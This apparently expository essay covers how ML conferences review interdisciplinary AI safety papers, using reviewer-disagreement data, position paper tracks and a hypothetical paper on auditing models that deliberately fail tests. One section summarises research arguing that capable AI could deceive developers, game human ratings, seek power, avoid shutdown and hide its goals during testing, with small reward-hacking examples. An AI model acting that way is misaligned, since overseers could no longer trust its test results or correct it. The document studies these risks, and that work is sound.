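Another example suggests that the deception-audit paper might belong outside the main track. *Fairness Through Awareness*, a 2011 paper by Dwork and colleagues, defines fairness towards individuals and gives an algorithm for achieving it. NeurIPS considers "General" and "Theory" but prefers the Evaluations & Datasets Track, because it sees the main contribution as a new fairness metric. It recommends the same track for a use-inspired paper on medical AI that reports a negative result, because that paper is mostly about evaluation.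 The deception-audit paper is also about evaluation, and its definition supports a new measure.

The authors therefore have to guess how NeurIPS would classify their paper. They can't hedge by submitting similar versions under two types or tracks, since the organisers desk-reject such papers. If they choose well, their reviewers may get fairer instructions, but they may still be the same reviewers, since NeurIPS presents the types as a guide to interpreting the criteria and doesn't mention using them to match papers with reviewers.

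### From the authors' reply to the decision

At ICML, the discussion between authors and reviewers has three rounds: the authors' rebuttal, the reviewer's follow-up and the authors' answer to that. Each message can have up to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. This is plenty of space to report a new experimental result, but less suited to persuading a reviewer that the meaning of "deception" is a proper subject for a machine learning paper. Reviewers must then write a final justification, which the authors can read, explaining whether the reply addressed their main concerns.

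The area chair has usually formed a view by then. Before the authors reply, NeurIPS area chairs write a provisional summary in which they are supposed to place each paper in one of three groups: papers with problems too large for a reply to fix, the few that are clearly good enough, and those that need clarification. For the last group, the area chair lists the questions that matter and should be ready to accept the paper if the authors answer them all. This list could help the deception-audit team a great deal. If the area chair asks only whether the third condition rules out caution, the team can devote its reply to that and ignore a reviewer's passing complaint about philosophy.

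NeurIPS also asks area chairs to correct for biases in the reviews. Its handbook says that "unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't," to the advantage of more mainstream work. This is the organisers' impression, and they give no figures for how often it happens. The handbook also asks area chairs to encourage risk and to remember that not every paper needs extensive computational experiments.

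Area chairs have considerable freedom to act on this advice, since NeurIPS expects them to make good decisions and not merely to chair a discussion. They can accept an unusual paper that reviewers disliked, or reject one that reviewers liked as long as they justify the rejection.

### A paper that ICML rejected and ICLR accepted

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann report that this second thing happened at ICML in 2023 to their well-known AI safety paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2024). The paper argues that an AI system with human-level abilities could learn to deceive its developers if they trained it as they train today's most capable models. That training includes fine-tuning, in which developers reward a model for outputs that people rate highly.

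The argument has three steps. A model that understands how people are training it could exploit their mistakes to earn high ratings. It could also learn goals that its developers never intended. Finally, a model with such goals would have reasons to gain power, avoid being shut down and hide those goals during testing.

Some of this already happens on a small scale. In one experiment, a system that was supposed to grab a ball with a claw learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grab the ball. In another, an agent that needed keys to open boxes learned to collect keys for their own sake, even when it had more than it could use. Getting from these cases to a very capable and deceptive system requires extrapolation and conceptual work, including a three-part definition of what it means for a neural network to plan towards goals that it represents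 internally.

In August 2022, Ngo published *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* as a forum report, a concise introduction for people who already knew machine learning. A preprint with the same title went up on arXiv on 30 August. The team then submitted the paper to ICML, which rejected it despite what they describe as favourable reviews.

Ngo wrote on Twitter that ICML allowed position papers but considered the team's key concerns too "speculative", which made the paper "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". These quotations appear in *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper, whines on twitter*, a post on SneerClub, a Reddit forum that mocks the rationalist community. The post is openly hostile to Ngo but doesn't dispute his account, which is still only one side's account of a confidential decision.

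The post also makes a case for the rejection. It quotes ICML's criteria at the time, which allowed theoretical or empirical papers. ICML would judge results by how far the authors had objectively established them "and/or their potential for scientific and technological impact". According to the post, the paper was neither theoretical nor empirical, and publishing it would have lent the prestige of machine learning to a set of science-fiction beliefs.

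The serious argument behind the mockery is that a reviewer can check a proof or look for flaws in an experiment, but can't check a prediction about systems that nobody has built. Readers who find the prediction in a conference's proceedings may assume that somebody checked it. Ngo and colleagues themselves say that people should be cautious when reasoning about phenomena that nobody has cleanly observed or formalised. Favourable reviews don't remove this difficulty, since a reviewer can enjoy a paper and think its topic important without being able to tell whether its main claim is true.

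A position paper argues for a view, so a conference that invites position papers has little reason to reject one for lacking new technical work. The criteria are joined by "and/or", so a paper could apparently qualify through its potential impact alone. Ngo and colleagues also argue against waiting for firmer results, because nobody can yet look inside a neural network and verify how it will behave, new abilities can appear with little warning, and the field moves fast. By the time researchers have established the danger objectively, it may be too late to prepare for it.

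This last argument shows that such work should be published somewhere, but not that ICML had to publish it. The inconsistency is a stronger objection. A chair could reasonably have rejected the paper for claiming more than its evidence supported, but the reasons Ngo reported nearly amount to rejecting it for being a position paper.

ICLR published the paper in 2024, after Ngo and colleagues had made revisions directly relevant to ICML's complaint. They call the published version a position paper in both the abstract and introduction. It includes a section on why early, informal analysis is worth doing, with a note that the paper mainly offers conceptual analysis of existing findings, "as is typical for ICLR position papers". The note refers to "this reviewed manuscript", which suggests that they wrote it with reviewers in mind. They also justify many claims in long endnotes in an appendix.

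The published version also contains new measurements. Earlier researchers had asked language models questions about their own design and training, with inconclusive results. Ngo and colleagues gave the questions to GPT-4, which answered 85 per cent correctly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after ICML's submission deadline, so the paper originally sent to ICML cannot have included this result.

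The tone changed too. The earlier abstract, as quoted in SneerClub's post, said that misaligned systems "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world". The ICLR abstract has no such sentence and presents the paper as a study of the technical difficulty of fine-tuning "hypothetical AGI systems". The team doesn't seem to have changed its mind, since the preprint's abstract, as revised in March 2024, still argues that very capable systems could learn goals that conflict with human interests without substantial efforts to prevent this.

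These revisions probably helped, but the paper also went to a different conference, where the new reviewers and area chair might have liked it more anyway. Machine learning researchers had also spent a year using ChatGPT and GPT-4, which may have made the topic seem less like science fiction. A single paper can't show which of these mattered most.

A team in the same position today could try a position paper track. ICML now gives reviewers of position papers a separate form, with instructions not to comment on whether they agree with the position. But the deception-audit paper might be too technical for such a track. In 2025, NeurIPS desk-rejected "semi-technical papers" from its position track because it considered them better suited to the technical track (NeurIPS, 2025). Most of them argued for adopting their authors' own technical approach. The deception-audit paper could look much the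 same, since its audit rule would have regulators use the paper's own three-condition test.

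## Why reviewers apply different standards of novelty

Two groups of reviewers at the same conference often disagree about ordinary machine learning papers, and any claim about interdisciplinary papers has to allow for that. ICLR's acceptance of a paper that ICML had rejected is therefore not enough to show that ICML's reviewing was biased against interdisciplinary work.

### How often two committees disagree

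NeurIPS organisers tested how consistently committees judge the same paper in 2014 and again in 2021, by sending about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), who ran the 2021 conference, report the later experiment's results for 882 papers in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Neither committee knew about the other's review. Submitting authors found out just before they received their reviews and had to answer each set separately.

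| Outcome in 2021 | Papers |
|---|---|
| Both committees recommended acceptance | 99 |
| One recommended acceptance and the other rejection | 203 |
| Both recommended rejection | 462 |
| Authors withdrew the paper after seeing the reviews | 118 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0 per cent. For comparison, suppose each committee had accepted papers at random with probability $p$. The two would then disagree whenever one said yes and the other no, which has probability

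$$2p(1-p) = 2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 \approx 0.351$$

at the actual average acceptance rate of 22.7 per cent. So the committees did better than a lottery, but they still disagreed about two-thirds as often as a lottery would have.

The figures look worse from an author's point of view. One committee rejected 50.6 per cent of the papers that the other accepted, and accepted 14.9 per cent of those that the other rejected, counting withdrawn papers as rejected. The 2014 experiment was smaller and so less precise, but its results were similar. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9 per cent. Disagreement did not rise between the two experiments, although submissions increased more than fivefold and many researchers complain that reviewing has become more arbitrary as the conference has grown.

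Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs about the disputed papers. In 48 per cent of the answers, the area chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In other, more serious cases, one committee sometimes found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite conclusions.

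In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 NeurIPS conference, use a simulation to argue that the inconsistency comes from reviewers' subjective opinions. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, they attribute about half of the variation in recommendations to subjectivity. If they are right, a second committee often has different tastes but no better judgement. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise at ICLR between 2017 and 2025 without duplicating any papers. Its two simulated committees of three reviewers each disagree about as often as the real committees did at NeurIPS in 2021.

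The 2021 experiment may slightly overstate the noise, because some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper. For 50 papers, they answered only that committee.

At NeurIPS, then, roughly one rejected paper in seven would have got in unchanged with different reviewers, so the later success of Ngo and colleagues' paper at ICLR is weak evidence of bias at ICML. Stronger evidence would have to come from many papers. It might show, for example, that a conference accepts 25 per cent of ordinary submissions but only 15 per cent of interdisciplinary ones of similar quality. Beygelzimer and colleagues don't give separate figures for interdisciplinary papers.

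Reviewers of interdisciplinary papers may also disagree because their disciplines reward different contributions and each reviewer knows only part of the relevant literature. A new combination of known parts may not look new to any specialist, and the same word can mean different things in different subfields. The best evidence on these causes comes from medical grant proposals, journals in the physical sciences, and fellowship panels in the humanities and social sciences. None of it comes from AI safety papers, so any effects there could be much larger or smaller.

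### Disciplines reward different contributions

*Beyond blind faith* (Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow, 2006) examines 12 American panels that awarded fellowships across the humanities and social sciences. It draws on 81 interviews, mostly with panellists shortly after the panels had met, about which proposals they had liked and why.

Many of the disputes were about what a good project should contain. A historian complained that a colleague had "this one standard, the hypothesis", and applied it even to proposals that were not testing one. A geographer was angry with a political scientist over a proposal about how people use claims of sickness to organise protests. The political scientist wanted to know how many people were actually sick, which was a reasonable question but not the one the project was studying.

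Applicants who try to satisfy two disciplines can end up satisfying neither. An art historian said that traditional art historians see students who bring anthropology into their work as closet anthropologists, while anthropologists don't take them seriously because their framework comes from art history. A specialist on China wanted every project to satisfy specialists in its own discipline before the panel considered whether it would be useful to anyone else. This seems fair for a project with one home discipline, but the deception-audit paper has three. Under a strict version of the rule, it would have to satisfy specialists in all three before it got any credit for connecting the disciplines.

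Researchers in computing report similar problems. *Not real or too soft?* (2025) surveyed people who publish interdisciplinary work in software engineering. Some complained that reviewers had rejected interview studies for having too few participants. One replied that people from marginalised groups are hard to recruit and that qualitative research does not need hundreds of interviews. These accounts give only the respondents' side, and some reviewers may have been right about the sample size.

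### Reviewers know only part of the literature

A reviewer can judge novelty only against work she knows. One of Lamont's interviewees, an English professor, gave high marks to proposals from unfamiliar fields because they sounded exciting, and then heard another panellist say the work was not original. A historian thought a proposal on Russia looked good until a specialist said there were already eleven books on the subject in Russian.

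*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on the effect of expertise. An American medical school had invited short proposals for research on endocrine-related disease and received 150. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators, only some of whom had published on the disease. Each evaluator rated the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, without seeing the applicants' names. This produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs.

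The team measured each pair's intellectual distance by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's publications. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. In the team's preferred analysis, which controlled for each proposal's quality and each evaluator's generosity, the most distant pairs scored 0.86 points higher than the closest. This is a sizeable difference, given that the standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6. The random assignment also makes it unlikely that experts received worse proposals by chance.

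The team attributes this to experts noticing more faults. It doubts that evaluators were marking down rivals, partly because scores rose steadily with a proposal's distance from the evaluator's expertise, whereas rivalry should have produced a sharp drop for the very closest work. Most of the panellists who spoke to Lamont and colleagues also thought people were hardest on proposals from their own field. One panel chair said that the more Middle East specialists a panel had, the fewer Middle East proposals it funded.

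This suggests that a machine learning reviewer of the deception-audit paper will be strictest about the experiment and too easily impressed by the definition, while a philosopher will do the reverse. However, Boudreau and colleagues used only medical researchers as evaluators, and warn that the distances between them were more like those between subfields than between disciplines. A machine learning researcher reading moral philosophy may be so far from her own subject that she dismisses the work instead of judging it generously.

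Oxley (2025) found some sign of this in *Partial and particularistic*, a study of grant panels that combined observation with interviews. She reports that individual panellists' assessments of interdisciplinary proposals are partial and tend towards "cognitive particularism" (roughly, a preference for work that shares one's own scientific outlook). Boudreau's result does not rule this out, because a reviewer can judge the details of work in her field harshly and still think that her field's methods are the right ones.

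Reviewers don't always notice gaps in their own expertise. In the software engineering survey, 14 participants described reviewers who lacked expertise in the paper's methods or interdisciplinary topic. Conferences have more systematic evidence on ethics review, where reviewers must decide whether a paper needs outside specialists. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

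### New combinations of familiar parts

Suppose the deception-audit paper does get three specialist reviewers. The machine learning reviewer knows of an earlier experiment in which researchers told models their scores would have consequences. The philosopher knows of a similar causal definition of lying, and the policy analyst has seen regulators in another industry repeat a test under different conditions. Each could correctly report that their part of the paper adds little.

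The paper might still be new as a whole. If nobody had connected these three parts before, its contribution lies in the connections, which no reviewer was responsible for judging. In *Conclave in the Tower of Babel*, a study of how panels review interdisciplinary proposals, Laudel (2006) writes that peer review depends on colleagues who work on similar topics in the same field, and that no such colleagues exist for a new synthesis of expertise.

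Boudreau and colleagues measured this kind of novelty. A professional librarian gave each proposal a set of standard medical keywords, and the team calculated what share of the possible keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of life sciences research. A proposal could therefore count as highly novel even if every keyword was common.

Evaluators gave the most novel proposals lower scores. Going from the least to the most novel proposal was associated with a 2.67-point drop in score, but the relationship was not linear. Scores rose with small amounts of novelty, and the overall drop came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

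This result is weaker than the one about expertise. The team could not assign novelty at random, and it had the background information it needed for only 689 of the 2,130 pairs. It controlled statistically for quality but could not rule out that very unusual combinations really do tend to work out worse. The evaluators were also rating impact, so they may have recognised that an idea was new but doubted that it would succeed. That would be a judgement about significance, even though the applicant receives the same low score.

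Reviewers are sometimes right to doubt that a new combination of topics is a contribution. A paper combining hacking tests with medieval theology would contain many new keyword pairs, but a reviewer would still want to know how the theology helped the research.

### Different meanings of "AI alignment"

Reviewers who agree about all of this may still disagree because they understand a paper's central term differently. In the ICML position paper *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue that "AI alignment" covers at least three ideals.

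| Ideal | When a system counts as misaligned | What researchers want to align |
|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | It falls short of doing what people want it to do | Measurable behaviour on particular tasks |
| Social Judiciousness | Its outputs create or worsen harmful social trends where people use it | Deployed systems in their social setting |
| Takeover Avoidance | It optimises for undesirable effects in the real world | The goals of very capable future systems |

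These ideals can conflict. Reducing a language model's tendency to "hallucinate", or make up false information, makes the model more reliable and may limit the spread of misinformation. But researchers worried about takeover may object because it makes the model more competent without making its goals safer. A model that understands its situation better may also be better at deliberately failing tests, which the deception-audit paper tries to detect.

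If the deception-audit team describes its work as alignment research, its reviewers could compare it with three different literatures. A reviewer who thinks of alignment as reliability may see the drop from 70 to 45 solved exercises as another case of a model being sensitive to its prompt, which is already well known. A reviewer concerned with social harm may ask who gets hurt and find no answer in the paper. A reviewer worried about takeover will probably think the topic is important, but may already know of several similar experiments. The word "audit" is also ambiguous. Jha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act does not separate these concerns when it discusses auditing, although checking a model for demographic bias requires different methods from checking whether it can copy itself without human help. A policy reviewer who expects a bias audit could find the three-condition test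 irrelevant.

Jha and colleagues accept that some work, such as filtering a model's training data, can serve more than one ideal. But they think anyone who objects that the ideals mostly support one another in practice should have to argue for that claim, and they have not found such an argument in the literature.

Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they want to align and with what, and that major venues divide alignment into subareas, each with its own pool of reviewers. They support the second proposal with a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite their own communities. This is good evidence of two communities, but it doesn't show that members of one misjudge papers from the other. Jha and colleagues defend their argument as conceptual groundwork for later measurement.

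Separate pools would probably help a paper that clearly pursues one ideal, but they could harm one that pursues two, since reviewers in either pool might send it to the other. Jha and colleagues are cautious about their own proposal for a related reason. They do not want venues to treat their three categories as the only ones. Stating the intended meaning of "alignment" in the introduction avoids these problems and takes only a few sentences.

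### Do interdisciplinary papers fare worse?

Each of these causes could lower a paper's chances, but we can't tell from them how much difference they make overall. The largest study of journals is *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025), which analysed 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals between 2018 and 2022. Its data include papers that the Institute of Physics's publishing company rejected as well as those it accepted.

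They measured how interdisciplinary each paper's topic was, using the title and abstract, and separately how interdisciplinary its references were. Both measures use the same formula:

$$I = 1 - \sum_{i}\sum_{j} s_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the share belonging to discipline $i$, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between disciplines $i$ and $j$. The score is 0 if everything belongs to one discipline. It rises as the paper draws on more disciplines, draws on them more evenly, or combines disciplines that are less similar.

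Suppose the abstract of the deception-audit paper is 50 per cent computer science, 30 per cent philosophy and 20 per cent political science. Suppose the similarity is 0.2 between computer science and philosophy, 0.1 between computer science and political science, 0.4 between philosophy and political science, and 1 between each discipline and itself. The topic score is then 0.49. If 90 per cent of the references are to computer science and 5 per cent to each of the other two, the reference score is only 0.16. The abstract therefore covers a much broader mix of disciplines than the references do.

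Papers with broad topics and narrow references fared worst in the study. An increase of one standard deviation in the topic score was associated with a 1.2 percentage point lower chance of acceptance, while the same increase in the reference score was associated with a 0.9 point higher chance. Both associations were roughly twice as strong when the researchers held the other score fixed. Papers with broad topics did not do worse if their references were also broad. In Hindi's *Does interdisciplinarity pay off?* (2025), a University of Michigan article about the study, Teplitskiy suggests that papers with broad topics do worse because pleasing several audiences is difficult, whereas broad references may reflect the benefits of drawing on more knowledge.

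The results also differed by type of journal. The publisher listed 28 of the 62 journals as interdisciplinary or under more than one subject, and in these journals both kinds of breadth were associated with better results. The penalty for broad topics appeared only in the other 34.

These differences are small compared with the noise at NeurIPS, and Xiang and colleagues conclude that the risk in peer review should not deter anyone from interdisciplinary work. That conclusion may not hold for AI safety, because the journals mainly cover the physical sciences and contain few papers that join distant fields, such as a physical science and a social science, let alone machine learning and moral philosophy. The study is also observational, and it includes only papers that the researchers could match to a public index, so its sample may lack many rejected papers that never appeared anywhere. If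 those papers were often broad in topic, the true penalty is larger than the study estimates.

Differences in quality are also hard to rule out. Xiang and colleagues controlled for the authors' publication records, but a team spread across three fields may still write a weaker paper. Bromham and colleagues found that interdisciplinary grant proposals won funding less often, and LSE's later *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?* raises the possibility that some of those proposals were not good enough.

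Common measures of novelty and interdisciplinarity overlap heavily, since both are based on unusual combinations among a paper's references. Xiang and colleagues cite research in which more novel papers did better at journals, which appears to conflict with Boudreau's finding on novelty. One explanation is that Boudreau's evaluators were reading proposals and had to guess whether an unusual combination would work, while journal reviewers can see the results. This difference would help the deception-audit paper's experiment, but its audit rule is still an untried proposal.

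### How mixed panels settle their differences

The panels that Lamont and colleagues studied had to rank proposals from many disciplines, so their members developed informal rules. They deferred to whoever knew the subject best, judged each proposal by the standards of its own discipline, and avoided arguing about whose methods were better. An anthropologist who felt unable to judge the philosophy proposals always deferred to people with some expertise in the field.

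The panellists believed that these rules produced fair decisions. They trusted one another's verdicts partly because most of them were visibly harder on their own field, which made them seem impartial. This was easier for panellists from some disciplines than others. A historian admitted that he could be tough on history because it always did well, whereas colleagues described two philosophers as very eager to see philosophy win something.

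Panellists who deferred to an expert could not check whether her view was typical of her discipline, and the researchers did not follow the winning projects to see how they turned out, so the panellists' confidence in their decisions doesn't show that they were correct. When panellists lacked expertise, they sometimes relied on personal taste. One readily said that a proposal on dance had appealed to him because he loved modern dance.

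Deference also works best when a proposal has one home discipline. With the deception-audit paper, reviewers could defer to the philosopher on the definition and to the machine learning researcher on the experiment, but neither expert has the authority to say whether the experiment supports the definition. The panels had an advantage here over conference reviewers, because they met to discuss the proposals and their organisers had chosen people who appreciated interdisciplinary work.

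### One paper, two panels

The choice of reviewers can determine whether a paper is accepted, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose specialists would give the deception-audit paper 4 out of 10 for its technical part, because the experiment is sound but resembles earlier work. They would give its policy part 8 and its philosophy 7, because these are more original. Each reviewer scores the whole paper according to the part she understands, and the conference accepts papers with an average score of at least 6.

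| Panel | Scores | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three technical reviewers | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | Reject |
| One technical reviewer, one policy analyst, one philosopher | 4, 8, 7 | 6.3 | Accept |

Neither average is the correct one. The mixed panel gives each discipline a third of the vote, although most of the text is about the experiment. Weighting the scores by each part's share of the text gives

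$$0.7 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 7 + 0.1 \times 8 = 5.0$$

and the paper fails. On the other hand, length is a poor guide to importance, since an experiment needs several pages of procedure and an audit rule can fit into one sentence.

Now suppose the prompt in the third condition accidentally included a hint about how to solve the exercises. The model's recovery from 45 to 68 may then have nothing to do with removing its chance to mislead anyone. If so, the experiment can't distinguish deception from caution and provides no evidence that the audit rule works. The policy analyst and the philosopher assumed the experiment was sound when they gave their high scores, and they are unlikely to search the prompts for hints.

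If each technical reviewer independently has a 50 per cent chance of spotting the hint, three of them will all miss it 12.5 per cent of the time ($0.5^3$). The mixed panel, with only one technical reviewer, will miss it half the time and then accept the paper with the same average of 6.3. The true gap is probably smaller, because reviewers with similar training tend to overlook similar things. The NeurIPS experiment showed that a whole committee of machine learning reviewers can miss an incorrect proof.

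Spotting the error may not be enough either. If the technical reviewer lowers her score to 1, the average falls to 5.3 and the panel rejects the paper. If she lowers it only to 3, the average is exactly 6 and the paper gets in because two reviewers outvoted her on a question they couldn't judge. An area chair who reads her report can still reject the paper.

The technical panel has the opposite weakness. It would reject this paper with or without the hint, but it might well accept a paper with an excellent experiment and a definition of deception to which a philosopher could quickly find a counterexample.

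## Position paper tracks

Conferences can change their review criteria more easily than they can recruit philosophers to apply them. ICML changed its criteria in 2024 by opening a separate track for position papers, and NeurIPS opened one in 2025. Papers in these tracks don't need a new method or theorem, but they need a view about what should be done. The deception-audit team's audit rule is such a view.

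### How ICML judges a position

In its first call for position papers, ICML said that many important contributions to machine learning discuss a trend or defend a perspective, and so don't look like ordinary conference papers. The suggested topics included the concerns of AI safety researchers. A year earlier, ICML had rejected Ngo and colleagues' paper, reportedly for being too speculative. Only reviewers who opted in would judge position papers. They would mainly consider whether the perspective was compelling enough to deserve more exposure, and they did not have to agree with it.

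Under the six criteria that year, a paper had to state a clear position, support it, show that the topic was important, be likely to start a constructive discussion, read well, and engage with the relevant literature. Novelty was not required, so a paper could get in by making a strong case for a view that a few specialists already held but other researchers had overlooked. This suits an interdisciplinary safety paper that combines ideas already familiar in separate fields.

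Reviewers can't entirely keep their own opinions out of their scores. Suppose a reviewer thinks that language models never fail tests on purpose. She isn't allowed to mark the deception-audit paper down for being wrong, but she can honestly report that its topic is unimportant. The area chair then sees a low score for significance that comes from her disagreement.

For 2025, ICML added policy proposals to its examples of a position. It also required authors to include a section called "Alternative Views" in the main body, answering at least one serious opposing position. This gives reviewers something to check even when they can't tell whether the main claim is true. A machine learning researcher may not know how to define deception, but she can see whether the authors have answered the objection that a capable model would recognise all three conditions as tests. But authors choose which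 opposing positions to answer, and a reviewer who doesn't know the philosophical literature won't notice if they left out the best one.

The 2026 rules are stricter again. ICML now asks for a call to action, so that readers know "what steps should be taken by whom", which is roughly what a policy referee would ask about the audit rule. A position must also be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives", and requiring it to be non-obvious brings back something like novelty. In a smaller change of wording, authors must now show that their position is important, rather than their topic, as in 2025.

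The term "falsifiable" fits philosophical claims poorly. No experiment could show that a definition is false, but a counterexample can show that it is a bad one. For example, a simple model might leave exercises blank because its training rewarded it whenever evaluators underrated it. On one reading of the deception-audit team's definition, this model deceives people, even though it has no concept of evaluators. A philosopher might think this case refutes the definition, while a reviewer who expects testable predictions might say that nothing could refute it. The audit rule has a similar problem because it concerns what regulators should do. Reviewers can test only its factual assumptions, such as that a model which fails on purpose will score differently across the three conditions.

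ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified person to review in return for each submission, but it exempts position papers. The exemption helps teams with nobody to nominate, such as a group of philosophers and policy analysts, but it also means position papers add to the reviewing load without adding reviewers.

ICML's position paper track is small, with 75 papers in 2024 (ICML, 2024) and 73 in 2025 (ICML, 2025). The main track had more than 2,600 papers in 2024 and 3,260 in 2025, with acceptance rates of 27.5 and 27 per cent. ICML's fact sheets for those years omit the number of position paper submissions, so readers can't use them to tell which track was harder to get into. For 2026, ICML (2026) reported 24,661 main-track submissions and 6,552 acceptances (26.6 per cent), but gave no separate figure for position papers.

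### The pilot at NeurIPS

The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track credited ICML's track as their inspiration but wanted theirs to be different. At launch, the organisers wanted to hear from "the community that designed these methods" (NeurIPS, 2025), which seems to be aimed at machine learning researchers more than philosophers. The call's criteria were nearly the same as ICML's for 2025, except that NeurIPS required authors to discuss opposing views only where relevant.

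| Stage of the 2025 pilot | Papers | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 657 | 100% |
| Desk-rejected in the first screening | 140 | 21% |
| Considered in full | 496 | 75% |
| Accepted | 40 | 6% |

The first two figures come from an update that NeurIPS published during the process, and the last two from the chairs' later reflections (NeurIPS, 2025). The chairs put the number of submissions at "nearly 700", which may be loose rounding. They calculate an acceptance rate of about 8 per cent by dividing the 40 accepted papers by the 496 they considered in full.

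Chairs screened every submission by hand and looked at each desk rejection a second time. They rejected papers that had the wrong format, a title that did not express the argument, or an argument they had trouble understanding. The last reason could hurt interdisciplinary work, because an argument from an unfamiliar discipline can be hard to follow even when it is well written. Rejected authors at first received only a few words of explanation, for which the chairs apologised. A few papers went on to review after what the chairs called "pretty intense" internal debate.

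The chairs said they desk-rejected "semi-technical" papers because such papers raise questions "better addressed by technical reviewers". A reviewer who volunteered to judge arguments about copyright or regulation may not be able to check the benchmark scores that these papers offer as evidence. The chairs suggested that some of the papers might suit a workshop. The policy is sensible for a paper that mainly promotes a method, but it could leave the deception-audit paper without a suitable track, since main-track reviewers may give little credit for the audit rule and position-track chairs may decide that the experiment belongs elsewhere.

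Good papers could also be rejected because they needed specialist readers. The NeurIPS chairs accepted only 40 of 496 papers to give each author more attention, including new presentation formats and help with communicating the argument to the public. They wanted papers that would start a broad discussion, and they admitted turning down some excellent ones that required "specialized expertise that might limit broader engagement". A paper about what "deception" means could easily fall into this group. At ICML's main-track rate of 27 per cent, NeurIPS would have accepted about 134 papers, so many of the rejected ones may have been publishable.

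### No rebuttal, and late decisions

Authors in the pilot could not reply directly to their reviewers. They filled in a survey where they could describe how they would change the paper in response to the reviews, and could ask for adjudication if they suspected misconduct. The chairs had hoped for more civil exchanges, and cited research suggesting that rebuttals can be biased and expose reviewers to bullying. They say that area chairs considered the surveys carefully.

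Authors complained that they could not discuss possible changes with their critics. Part of the frustration came from the planned timetable, under which reviewers and area chairs were to finish their discussion by 28 August and the surveys were due on 4 September. A philosopher could explain in the survey that a reviewer had confused deception with lying, but the reviewer would already have finished discussing the paper.

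In the end the timetable slipped because about 35 per cent of reviewers did not respond. The chairs wanted at least three reviews for every paper. If each of three assigned reviewers independently has a 65 per cent chance of delivering, the chance that all three do is

$$0.65^3 \approx 0.27$$

so nearly three papers in four would need at least one emergency reviewer. Assigning five reviewers at the start would raise the chance of getting at least three reviews to about 76 per cent. The chairs did conclude that future organisers should assign more reviewers than they need.

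Emergency reviewers can keep the review process on schedule but may not preserve the mix of expertise. If the philosopher assigned to the deception-audit paper drops out, the chairs need a replacement within days, and the paper will often get its third review from another machine learning researcher who happens to be free.

Because the decisions were late, some authors received their rejections too late to submit to the next conference. Before the decisions came out, NeurIPS had emailed them a warning to prepare for resubmission. arXiv now requires proof of acceptance for computer science position papers, so a slow decision can also delay the preprint.

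Authors and reviewers also had too little guidance on what a good position paper looked like. NeurIPS promised in its author FAQ to provide more concrete review criteria, and the chairs later listed the need for clearer guidance, with examples, among the lessons of the pilot.

### What changed in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) announced the second round of its position paper track on 30 March and invited papers on topics from the merits of Bayesian learning to the social harms of AI agents. Under this call, reviewers judge position papers on novelty, rigour and significance, like papers in the other tracks. These criteria make it harder to publish a paper that argues for a familiar but neglected view, which might have been enough in 2025.

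Significance is still judged differently than in the main track. A paper has to contribute to a debate that interests the NeurIPS community or should interest it, though the debate may belong to a small group of specialists. Because the criterion includes "should", the deception-audit team can argue that machine learning researchers ought to care about a question they have so far left to regulators. But the team can't assume that readers know the background, and any explanation of how audits work has to fit in the same nine pages as the argument.

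The organisers accept methods from other disciplines "without restriction". Authors can support a position with reasoning, experiments or a synthesis of earlier work, though a pure literature review doesn't qualify. Claims about machine learning systems must be based on technical research, and authors may not use the urgency of their subject to excuse weak arguments. This last condition matters for AI safety, where researchers often say that the field can't wait for firm evidence. They can use that argument to show that a debate is important, but they must support their position in some other way.

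Authors can now state their paper's main disciplines or methods when they submit it. NeurIPS intends to use this information to assign reviewers and track which disciplines submit. It has not explained in the call how much weight a declared discipline will carry. In the invented assignment from the main-track discussion, the philosopher's similarity score was 0.35 and the third machine learning researcher's was 0.56, so a bonus of 0.2 for a declared interest in philosophy would still leave her out. Tracking disciplines may be more valuable than using them to assign reviewers. If NeurIPS published acceptance rates by declared discipline, researchers could begin to check whether interdisciplinary papers do worse there, which nobody can tell from the 2021 experiment.

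Other changes respond to complaints about the pilot. Many people had thought the 2025 track was biased against technical topics, and NeurIPS (2026) conceded that its pool of reviewers might have been skewed. It therefore planned to recruit reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks. This should give the deception-audit experiment more competent reviewers, but it could give the definition less competent ones if most of the extra reviewers are machine learning researchers who have never reviewed a philosophical argument.

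NeurIPS brought back the discussion between authors and reviewers, scheduling a week for it from 27 July and then a week for reviewers and area chairs to talk among themselves. Reviewers who submit their reviews late can now expect NeurIPS to withhold the reviews of their own papers, even papers in another track. Authors must also explain in up to 250 words why their paper belongs in the position track, and the chairs may reject it if it clearly fits a different one.

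NeurIPS planned to announce its decisions on 24 September 2026. The pilot's 8 per cent acceptance rate is probably a poor guide to those decisions, because the organisers had said they wanted acceptance rates to be more consistent across tracks. The 2025 chairs had also recommended a higher rate for future years.

### The screening for AI-written text

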